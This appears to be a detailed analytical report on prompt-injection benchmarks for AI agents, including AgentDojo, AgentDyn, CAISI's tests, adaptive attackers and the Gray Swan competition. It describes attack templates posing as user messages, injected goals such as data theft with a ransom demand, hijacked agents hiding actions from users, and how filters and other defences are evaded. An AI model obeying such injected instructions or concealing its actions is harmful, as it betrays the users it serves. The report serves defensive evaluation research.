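For their main comparison, Debenedetti and colleagues used a single attack, the "important message". This is a message written to look as if it came from the user, and it asks the agent to do something else before the original task. The attack hijacked GPT-4o in 47.7% of the 629 cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 33.9% and Cohere's Command R+ in 1.0%.

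Command R+ may have had a low attack success rate (ASR) because it was less capable, rather than because it was better at recognising attacks. It solved only 25% of the user tasks when there was no attack, compared with 69% for GPT-4o, and an agent that can't complete a task such as booking a hotel can't do it for an attacker either. More capable models were generally easier to hijack, so a model's ASR could rise from one generation to the next just because the model had become more competent.

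Attack success against GPT-4o also varied widely around the average. Attacks succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of the text the agent read there. One attacker goal in the Travel environment never succeeded. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker, and the agent often did only one of the two.

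The benchmark's attacks owed most of their success to one wording, the "important message". The three other templates succeeded in only 3.7%, 5.4% and 5.7% of cases on GPT-4o. Choosing the best of the four for each case raised the success rate to 57.55%, about 10 percentage points above the "important message" alone. (One table in the paper gives 57.7% for the "important message" alone, probably a misprint for 47.7%, since the best of the four can't score lower than one of them.) A developer who trained a model to ignore this one template could therefore make most of the 629 cases useless, even though they covered 27 goals and 97 tasks.

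The default attack also includes the names of the user and the model. It succeeded in 47.7% of cases with the correct names and 45.8% with no names, but only 23.7% when it used a rival model's name for GPT-4o. Running the attack on a newer model with the wrong model name could therefore make that model look twice as safe as it is.

### Scores on later models

Ideally, researchers would run the same attack on the same 629 cases with each new model. Only some of the published scores come close to this.

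CAISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The later scores in the table come from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

| Published | Model | ASR | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 11.3% | default attack, all 629 cases |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 47.7% | default attack, all 629 cases |
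| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.9% | default attack, all 629 cases |
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 11% | strongest existing attack, some Workspace tasks only |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 2% | with protective instructions; attack and version not stated |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast | 0% with reasoning, 3% without | with protective instructions; attack and version not stated |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 | 5% with reasoning, 1% without | with the instructions used in the product; attack and version not stated |
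| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 33% | attack, version and instructions not stated |

From GPT-4o onwards, the attack success rate falls from almost half to almost zero, then rises to a third. But only the first three rows are strictly comparable, and they include a rise. The attack worked three times as often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as on Claude 3 Opus, an older and less capable model. The rate of decline would be quite different depending on whether the series started with GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus.

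The fall from 33.9% to 11% is partly due to a real change in the model. CAISI confirms that the upgraded version resisted the previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor. The size of the fall is less certain because the 11% comes from a single environment.

The low Grok scores come from models with defenses in place. xAI ran Grok 4 with a system prompt (standing instructions) that contained its safety policy and a warning about jailbreaks. It wrote that earlier Grok models had been susceptible to hijacking, but it didn't publish a score without that prompt, so readers can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the prompt. The Grok 4 card also describes the attackers as "malicious tools and users", but the user in AgentDojo is always innocent, so xAI may have described the test loosely or changed it.

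xAI doesn't explain the 33% for Grok 4.20. Its score on AgentHarm, which measures how often an agent carries out openly malicious requests, also got worse, from 14% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning to 30%. The model may have become easier to misuse in general, or xAI may have tested it without the protective instructions. The system card still credits safety training with greatly improving robustness, in the same words as the card for Grok 4.1.

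AgentDojo also changed during this period. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, fixed bugs in the tasks, removed some poor ones, added new goals to Workspace and published the result as *AgentDojo-Inspect*. Most of the fixes, along with goals involving mass data theft, then went into the original AgentDojo. By June 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* counted more than 900 cases.

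Such additions can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Each new Workspace goal adds 40 cases, so seven new goals would add 280 and bring the total to 909. If none of the new attacks worked on GPT-4o, its ASR would drop from 48% to 33%, and if all of them worked, it would rise to 64%. Scores reported without a version number are therefore hard to compare over time.

The cleanest comparison between older and newer models comes from AgentDyn, in which Li and colleagues ran AgentDojo's default attack on their own tasks. The attack hijacked GPT-4o in 37.8% of cases, but OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1, both from 2025, in only 0.4% and 5.0%. For Anthropic's models, the attack's success rate fell from 11.9% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks, the attack and the testers were the same for every model. The newer models can't have learned to resist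 the attack by memorising the tasks, because the tasks weren't public when OpenAI and Anthropic released these models.

The newest models may still have learned to recognise the attack, which had been public since 2024. Li and colleagues think that the models' developers probably trained on it. This is plausible, but low scores alone can't prove it, because a model that had become better at ignoring injected instructions in general would score just as low.

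### The CAISI experiment

CAISI's experiment, published in January 2025, shows most clearly how much AgentDojo's default attacks could understate the risk. CAISI chose the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was one of the best models at resisting those attacks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model.

They randomly split the user tasks in the Workspace environment into two groups, developed their attacks on one group, and measured them on the other. An attack that depended on a peculiarity of one task would therefore have failed. This restriction is realistic because someone who sends Maria a malicious email usually doesn't know what task her agent will be doing when it reads the email.

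The testers measured the rise in ASR from 11% to 81% on tasks they had held back. The new attacks, which they wrote for Workspace, also worked in the Slack, Travel and Banking environments. A real attacker may therefore not need to know much about the system an agent works in.

The testers also looked at five injected goals separately. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to download and run a malicious program, and the most elaborate was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. The success rates already mentioned, 57% with one attempt at each goal and 80% with 25, are averages across these five. On a single attempt, running the malicious program often succeeded, while the large data theft rarely did. AgentDojo counts only one attempt per case, although an attacker who can email the user can usually try 25 times.

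CAISI gives no comparable figure for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If attackers who adapted to that model would also have succeeded about 80% of the time, the upgrade improved the benchmark score without making the model any safer from them. If they would have succeeded nearly 100% of the time, the upgrade made it modestly safer. In either case, the drop in the default attack's success rate was a poor measure of the remaining risk.

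Newer models may be harder to attack even when attackers adapt. Li and colleagues wrote their own adaptive attacks for three models on AgentDyn, which raised ASR from 0.4% to 2.1% on GPT-5 mini, from 5.0% to 5.6% on GPT-5.1 and from 0.9% to 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These increases are small compared with CAISI's, but they don't show that better attackers would fail. Li and colleagues say that research on attacks has fallen behind research on defences, and they call their benchmark's attacks relatively weak against the latest models.

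### How the tasks aged

CAISI replaced the attacks but kept most of the tasks. Li and colleagues argue that the tasks have also become too easy, in ways that favour certain defences.

Maria's request to compare three quotes resembles the 91 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that never make the agent change its plan. Before opening any email, the agent can plan to read three messages and add an entry to her calendar, so a defence that allows only these steps would protect her lease without hindering the task. But if the cheapest firm's email says that the customer must fill in a form to reserve the date, the agent has to do something it couldn't have planned, on a stranger's instructions, and the same defence would stop it.

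Every task in AgentDyn includes at least one helpful instruction of this kind, which AgentDojo's environments rarely contain. AgentDyn's tasks also average 7.1 steps and 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 and 1.4 in AgentDojo.

Task length can affect both how often agents complete their tasks and how often attacks succeed. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed all of AgentDyn's two-step tasks under attack but only 24% of those with more than ten steps. Attacks succeeded most often on tasks of about six steps. A benchmark of mostly short tasks could therefore miss the task lengths at which agents are easiest to hijack, though this pattern comes from one model.

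Li and colleagues also object to where AgentDojo puts some of its injections. In one task, the agent looks up an acquaintance's email address on her personal website, and the malicious instruction is part of her own text. She has no reason to attack anyone, so a defence can't use the instruction's source to tell that it is malicious. AgentDyn puts such instructions in an advertisement on the page, which a stranger could have bought. Attackers do sometimes break into other people's websites, so AgentDojo's setup is possible, but it assumes a stronger attacker than usual.

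### Defences that did well on AgentDojo

Li and colleagues tested ten defences that had mostly done well on older benchmarks. The table gives AgentDyn results for nine of them with GPT-4o as the agent. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | What it does | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Prompt sandwiching | repeats the user's request after each tool call | 63% | 56% | 31% |
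| Spotlighting | marks outside text as untrusted | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard2 | filters out suspected injections | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard | filters out suspected injections | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| ProtectAI | filters out suspected injections | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Tool Filter | selects the permitted tools before reading any data | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| CaMeL | turns the user's request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% | 0% |
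| Progent | updates the agent's permissions as it works | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | makes a plan and checks later departures from it | 30% | 27% | 1% |

On AgentDyn, no defence both stopped most attacks and left the agent as useful as before. CaMeL had kept the attack success rate near zero on AgentDojo while the agent remained useful, but on AgentDyn it completed no tasks. Tool Filter's utility under attack was 56% in the 2024 paper and 5% on AgentDyn.

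PromptGuard2 failed in a different way. It barely affected the agent when there was no attack, but when it detected an injection, it threw away the whole tool result. More than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. If Maria's agent used it, detecting the attack would also remove the price in the attacker's email, which is no loss to her. But if the injection were a stranger's comment on a page she needed, she would lose the whole page.

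Debenedetti and colleagues identified some of these weaknesses from the start. They found that ProtectAI's filter raised too many false alarms, which cut utility under attack to 21% on AgentDojo. They also warned that Tool Filter would fail if the agent couldn't know in advance which tools it needed, and suggested adding tasks that would expose this. But the benchmark contained too few such tasks for the failures to affect a defence's overall score.

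All of AgentDyn's tasks require replanning, whereas few of AgentDojo's do. Suppose a defence allows an agent to complete 80% of the tasks it can plan in advance and none of the others. It would score 75% on a benchmark with AgentDojo's mix of tasks, 40% if half the tasks required replanning, and 0% on AgentDyn. The most realistic score depends on how often people give their agents tasks that require replanning, which neither benchmark measures. A company whose agent only pays one kind of invoice might still reasonably choose CaMeL, because the agent can plan those payments in advance.

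The test set-up may also have affected the results. Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. This allowed automatic scoring but removed a safeguard that could stop some attacks in real use. Hao Li, the first author, had also led the development of two of the tested defences, PIGuard and DRIFT. PIGuard did badly, while DRIFT kept the most utility of the four defences that restrict what an agent may do.

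The tenth defence, Meta SecAlign, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model trained to follow the user and ignore instructions in outside data. It had the best balance of task completion and security on AgentDyn, completing 53% of tasks under attack with an ASR of 9.0%. On AgentDojo, it had completed about 80% of tasks with an ASR of 1.9%.

Li and colleagues conclude from the higher ASR that their attacks are more demanding than AgentDojo's. But the attacks used the same wording, and undefended GPT-4o had a lower ASR on AgentDyn (37.8%) than in the original AgentDojo results (47.7%). Another possible explanation is that Meta SecAlign protects best on short, simple tasks like those in AgentDojo. In that case, its 1.9% ASR on AgentDojo would have been too optimistic even for an attacker who never changed the template.

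### What AgentDojo is still good for

A high success rate for the default attack is still informative. If a template that has been public since 2024 really works on Grok 4.20 in a third of cases, the model has a problem, and no adaptive attack is needed to show it. Marx and Dessmann wanted to keep old email worms on the WildList for the same reason. Developers can also easily rerun the test after each update to check that an old weakness hasn't returned.

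A low score is much less informative, and small differences between low scores mean almost nothing. An ASR of 2% on 629 cases means about 13 successful attacks, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point from chance. Chance could therefore explain the gap between Grok 4 at 2% and Grok 4 Fast without reasoning at 3%, even if xAI tested them in the same way.

The environments have lasted better than the attacks. CAISI used them for its experiment, and *AutoDojo* uses them to test attacks that it rewrites for each target. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers in all four environments to see whether conclusions about which models are safer change with the test conditions. All of this work relies on the simulated mailboxes and accounts and the programs that check them, which still work when a model learns to ignore an attack template.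 CAISI's staff needed only several days to fix the bugs they found and add new goals.

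## Published defences retested by attackers who adapt

Developers of prompt injection defences usually cite a low attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo or a similar benchmark as evidence that their defences work. Researchers can test this protection by keeping the defence and the tasks the same but replacing the benchmark's attacks with an attacker who sees the result of each attempt and tries again. CAISI ran this kind of test on one undefended model. Later studies ran it on defences, and many did much worse than their developers had reported.

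### Access and budget

The attacker in these tests is usually a program that rewrites its injection after each run of the agent.

Attackers differ in what they can see. An attacker with full access can examine the model's internal numbers and calculate how each wording change would affect the output. Others see only the agent's replies and actions, and some learn only whether the attack worked. Maria's bogus removal firm can't see how her agent reasons or how her filter scores an email, but it will know the attack worked if it receives her lease.

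Attackers also differ in how many attempts they can make, which may be six or many thousands, so a test result measures how well a defence works against a particular attacker.

### Twelve defences against a strong attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, allowed themselves plenty of computing power and chose the attack method that seemed most likely to beat each defence. In some tests, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most successful injections so far. In others, they trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

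| Approach | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| Rewording the prompt | Prompt sandwiching | over 95% |
| Rewording the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering | ProtectAI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% each |
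| Filtering | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | over 80% |
| Checks hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly defend against jailbreaks. The figure for Data Sentinel is how accurately the hijacked model did the attacker's task.

With AgentDojo's own attacks, ASR was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and Meta SecAlign's developers had reported 2%. The validity ratios are therefore about 0.01 and 0.02, so the static test missed almost all of the vulnerability that adaptive attacks found. These ratios are approximate because the static and adaptive figures may not cover the same cases. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), which reused the scenarios from this study, reports 80 of them, far fewer than the full benchmark has. Nasr and colleagues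 also warn against ranking the defences by these figures, since they tested each defence on the benchmark its developers had used. But they checked every attack by hand for tricks that only fooled the scoring, so judging errors are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

Most of these defences failed because they relied on recognising an attack or on steering the model's attention. Filters flag text that reads like a command, but many successful injections read like ordinary office notices. A filter strict enough to catch those would also block much legitimate text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request, which doesn't help if the injection is presented as a step needed to fulfil that request.

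MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON treats the call as coming from the injected text. The search program had no information about the second run, but it still found injections that worked only in the first.

On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them took part and one success was enough. But it does show that a defence can withstand a good automated attack and still fail against one of many human attackers.

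All 12 defences are designed to make the model behave better or to detect bad text. *AutoDojo* points out that none of them restricts what the agent is allowed to do, so the results don't show how well defences such as CaMeL and Progent would have worked.

### Image classifiers went through this earlier

Researchers studying image classifiers had seen published defences fail in the same way. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. An attacker with full access to the classifier usually finds one by calculating the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and then changing the pixels in the direction that increases the error most.

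Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven made the gradient useless to the standard attack, for example by altering the image at random before classifying it. The classifier was as easy to fool as before, but the attack could no longer find the changes to an image that would fool it. The researchers approximated the missing gradients, or averaged over the randomness, and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Under attack, the six classified at most 9% of images correctly.

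One of the other two defences used adversarial training, in which developers keep generating new attacks against the model during training. The model still classified 47% of images correctly, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its developers' claims.

Researchers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented 13 more defences, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test by their own developers. The developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to theirs. The attacks that succeeded were usually simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

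Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack tailored to it. Language models can now do some of that tailoring, so the conclusion may be too strong. Their results are still a good reason to distrust a defence that has withstood only its developers' attacks.

At least one defence for image classifiers, adversarial training, has continued to hold up in tests, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports. However, it scales poorly to large models, protects only against the kinds of change used in training and reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

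### An attacker with a small budget

*AutoDojo* uses a much weaker attacker than Nasr and colleagues did. The attacker knows what kinds of defence exist but not which one the agent uses or what the user has asked for. Its only feedback is how many of the agent's runs each injection hijacked. A language model reads the list of earlier attempts with their scores, guesses why some failed and writes a new one. After six attempts, it keeps the best.

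The researchers ran this attacker on 389 cases from three of AgentDojo's four environments. They left out Workspace because in more than half of its cases the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. These are the results for agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model:

| Defence | User tasks completed, no attack | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
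| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard's 28% is about half the rate without a defence, so the filter helped, though the agent also completed far fewer tasks. The attack's success rate also depends heavily on the model behind the filter. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded in 4.6% of cases on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

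Even static scores can vary widely between studies. Spotlighting had a static ASR of 52% here but 1% in Nasr and colleagues' tests, presumably because the two studies used different models.

The adaptive figure is lower than the static one where the attacker's new injections succeeded less often than the old template, which *AutoDojo* doesn't let the attacker reuse. Taking the higher of the two figures, the attack success rate against Progent was 8.2% and its validity ratio was 1.

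Progent held up because it limits the agent's tool calls to those the user's task seems to need, so rewording an injection doesn't help much. ROPE, developed by some of the benchmark's researchers, blocks a tool call if a sensitive detail such as an account number came from outside text. But the attacker practised on versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a cheaper helper model than those in the final test, so an attacker who practised on the final versions might do better.

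Nearly all of the protection on Claude Haiku 4.5 came from the model rather than DRIFT. ASR rose from 0.3% to 1.5% (1 case to 6) with DRIFT, and from 1 case to 7 without any defence. DRIFT also reduced the share of tasks completed from 70% to 46%. These figures come from single runs, so a difference of one case could easily be luck.

Doubling the attacker's budget from six attempts to twelve didn't help much. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate was 26.0% after two attempts, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. When the researchers showed the attacker the filter's scores and the reasons for each failure, the rate fell to 23.4%, because the attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent ignored.

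Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left more open. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, they succeeded in 17% of cases when the user specified everything and 54% when the user let outside text decide what to do. The second figure comes from only 24 cases based on four tasks, but the pattern was the same with other filters. Maria's request to compare three quotes is probably safer than telling her agent to do whatever the removal firms ask.

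*PIArena* (2026) also found that adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than static ones against nearly all the defences it tested. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks in total, and every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user received it, and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But that code only had to keep known secrets out of replies, and it is harder to write code that can tell whether the user wanted a payment.

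### More attempts, or better ones

An adaptive attacker gets more attempts than a static test allows, so a higher attack success rate (ASR) may come from persistence rather than learning. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates the two effects.

They wrote 21 scenarios and had three leading models attack one another, and themselves, for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, while the defender started each one afresh, much as an agent might treat each new email. In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6, 0% against GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over 15 rounds, the rates rose to 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising when the test stopped. (In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

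Repeated attempts alone could explain much of this. If each attempt against Gemini had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 14% of contests. Jain and colleagues therefore also ran three scenarios with an attacker that had 15 attempts but no memory of earlier ones. It succeeded in none of 36 contests, while the attacker with memory succeeded in 13 of 36, so learning from failure made the difference in those scenarios at least.

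They then replayed the successful attacks unchanged. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had originally worked on, but in only 12% on the other two models. A set of attacks collected against one model can therefore be a poor test of another as soon as the set is released, before any developer has trained on it.

Simple defences sometimes worked even though the attacker could adapt. Adding one paragraph that told the defender to trust its main task over later additions that contradicted it reduced successful attacks from 110 to 70 out of 270 across six scenarios. Successful attacks fell from 23 to zero in two scenarios that relied on fake authority, but stayed at 18 in a scenario about protecting a password.

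The models in this test only wrote answers and didn't use any tools, so the rates don't transfer directly to agents.

### Training on more varied attacks

Training on adaptive attacks is one possible fix for a defence that fails because it was trained on a few fixed templates, but *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* found that this can backfire. The researchers added attacks from an adaptive program to the training data, but the program had converged on variations of two templates that worked. After training, an unfamiliar type of attack succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

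The RETA defence rewards the attacking program for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding. It also trains the agent to write down, before each action, whether that action follows from the user's request, which an attacker can't change no matter how often they reword an injection.

The researchers tested RETA and seven existing defences with six adaptive attack methods. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the highest attack success rate against each existing defence averaged 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Part of that increase may come from running the adaptive attacks on only 40 vulnerable cases.

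| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Static ASR, average of five attacks | Adaptive ASR, average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The three defences performed almost equally well in the static test. Against adaptive attacks, PIGuard was no better than having no defence, while RETA's average attack success rate didn't rise. The most successful single attack on RETA worked in 3 of the 40 cases.

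These results are encouraging, but Meta SecAlign's 12.5% is a reason for caution. Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% attack success rate against a defence of the same name, with a different attacker and probably a different model. Only the RETA team has attacked RETA in these tests, and many of the image defences were in the same position before Tramèr and colleagues attacked them. The RETA team also reports runs in which the agent wrote that the injected goal was untrustworthy but still carried it out.

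### Which attacker should a test assume?

Nasr and colleagues say they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence isn't secure if someone can beat it by running a cluster of graphics processors for a day. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the system and has plenty of resources, because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once attackers learn how it works.

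The main objection is that these retests measure the worst case, while most users want to know their typical risk. A 96% ASR doesn't mean that 96% of the malicious emails Maria receives would hijack her agent. Most of the people who send them won't have studied her defence, and many will send the same text to thousands of people. As Lowd and Meek argued about spam, attackers put in the effort only if the reward is large enough. *AutoDojo* also objects to the attacker's access. Nasr and colleagues sometimes used feedback from people, the defence's internal scores and the agent's reasoning. Attacks that use these show that a defence can be broken in principle, but they are hard to repeat as a benchmark and rely on more than an outsider would have.

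A defence that a determined attacker can break may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend filters as a limited part of a larger defence, because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks.

*RAISED* goes further and defends the static test as a measure of something different from what an adaptive test measures. Against AgentDojo's static attacks, the training method reduced the attack success rate on Google's Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. The share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack fell by only one percentage point, and the share it completed under attack rose from 64.0% to 80.5%. That is a large improvement for someone who faces mostly mass-produced attacks, and an adaptive test wouldn't have measured it.

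But the researchers treat robustness to adaptive attacks as an open question, and they don't count the failure of their own automated attacker, PISmith, as evidence of robustness. Their caution looks right, because in the *AutoDojo* experiments PISmith did substantially better against other defences with the full training budget its developers had used. An automated attack may fail only because its search was too short or badly suited to the target.

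I think the static threat model is defensible if the claim stays that narrow, but it covers fewer attackers than it seems to. An attacker who cannot see Maria's agent can still rent the same model, install a popular filter and test attacks on that setup before emailing her. *AutoDojo*'s attacker needed only a few attempts and a count of how many succeeded.

The attacker's budget also affects how often attacks succeed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 13% of attacks succeeded against the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 34% succeeded at the maximum budget. Which figure is relevant to Maria depends on how much her lease is worth to an attacker.

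Results also depend on which attack program the testers use, and researchers often can't check one another's programs because many haven't released a working version. On the same 80 scenarios, a published program succeeded in 2, while the one in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* succeeded in 6 with only 25 queries. Two teams testing the same benchmark could therefore calculate validity ratios that differ by a factor of three.

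## Public competitions as a source of fresh attacks

Nasr and colleagues found that a crowd could beat defences that had held up against a search program. Public competitions use such crowds to collect new attacks. The organisers set up simulated agents, pay prizes to people who hijack them, and keep the successful attacks as test items. The best-documented competitions come from Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI systems.

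### Two conditions for success

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios included email assistants, shopping bots, coding agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Participants chose a scenario and a model whose name was hidden, then wrote the hostile part of something the agent would read, such as one comment in a list of product reviews. They succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model.

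Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, explains that an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user. If Maria's agent sent off her lease and then told her it had done so because an email asked it to, the attacker would score nothing. (The seven scenarios in which only a program did the scoring were an exception.)

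The second condition removed many hijacks from the count. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also passed in about 53% of those cases, which gives its ASR of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's reply passed in only 23.7% of such cases, so its ASR of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. In most of those cases, its reply revealed the attack or failed some other condition. Maria would want to know about the attack, but her lease would be gone whether or not the reply revealed it.

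### What the rates measure

The rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian argues that even 0.5% is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. However, the rate applies only to hostile inputs, so if Maria's agent reads 1,000 emails and two contain attacks, it applies to just those two emails.

The rate is also a poor guide to what would happen with those two emails. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that Maria's bogus removal firm wouldn't have. Gray Swan also made attacks easier by asking companies to turn off the filters that normally protect their models. By default it ran the models without their reasoning mode, which may have helped attackers too.

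But the 272,000 attempts include the failures of people who were still working out what to do. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, which seems wrong for an attacker who already has a tested attack. When the researchers reran attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. An attacker who copied one of those would do far better than 0.5%.

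Participants found at least one successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the main results, and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. These counts depend on how long the competition lasts. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate until the end, so a fourth week would probably have produced more.

### Rerunning the successful attacks

After the competition, the researchers removed duplicates and selected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran each attack once against every model. The results depended heavily on which model the attack had originally succeeded against.

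| Attacks that had beaten | Attacks in the set | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | more than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Qwen3 VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was one of the easiest to hijack. None of the attacks that had beaten it worked on Opus 4.5, while attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports this one-way pattern. The researchers suggest that, to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this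 weakness.

With only 44 attacks from Opus 4.5, the margin of error on a figure of 44% is about 15 percentage points, which is far too small to explain the difference. The result is harder to reconcile with the 12% transfer rate that Jain and colleagues found, though their attacks may have been more specialised, since a program had refined each one against a single opponent.

A single attack success rate (ASR) for the whole set can hide a model's weakness to the strongest attacks. Most of the 2,679 attacks were collected from successes against models that were easy to beat, with 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Opus 4.5. A new model that was vulnerable to all 44 of the strongest attacks but resisted the rest would have an ASR of 1.6%, which looks excellent.

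### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro

The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks in the set succeeded 16% of the time against it, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison favours the newer model, because some of the attacks were included for having beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for having beaten Gemini 3 Pro. The drop of almost two-thirds therefore overstates how much potency the attacks lost in one model generation.

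Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45% rate means about 1,206 attacks succeeded. If all 344 of its own attacks worked again, 862 of the other 2,335 succeeded, or 37%. If only half of its own attacks worked again, the others succeeded 44% of the time. So without its own attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored an estimated 37% to 44%, still more than twice the newer model's 16%.

The same correction matters more for a robust model. Without its own 44 attacks, Opus 4.5's rate on the full set would fall from 2.5% to between 0.9% and 1.7%.

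A model that wasn't in the competition keeps some advantage over one that was, even after the attacks recorded against the competing model are removed. Participants had tried their ideas on the 13 competing models and kept what worked, so even the attacks recorded against other models came out of a search that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a model that didn't compete can still do worse. When the researchers ran the set on a version of Kimi K2 without its reasoning mode, which hadn't competed, the attacks succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 30% for the version that had. Gemini 3 Pro probably did become harder to hijack with these attacks, but the rerun can't show whether it became equally hard to hijack with new ones, because nobody in the competition was trying to attack it.

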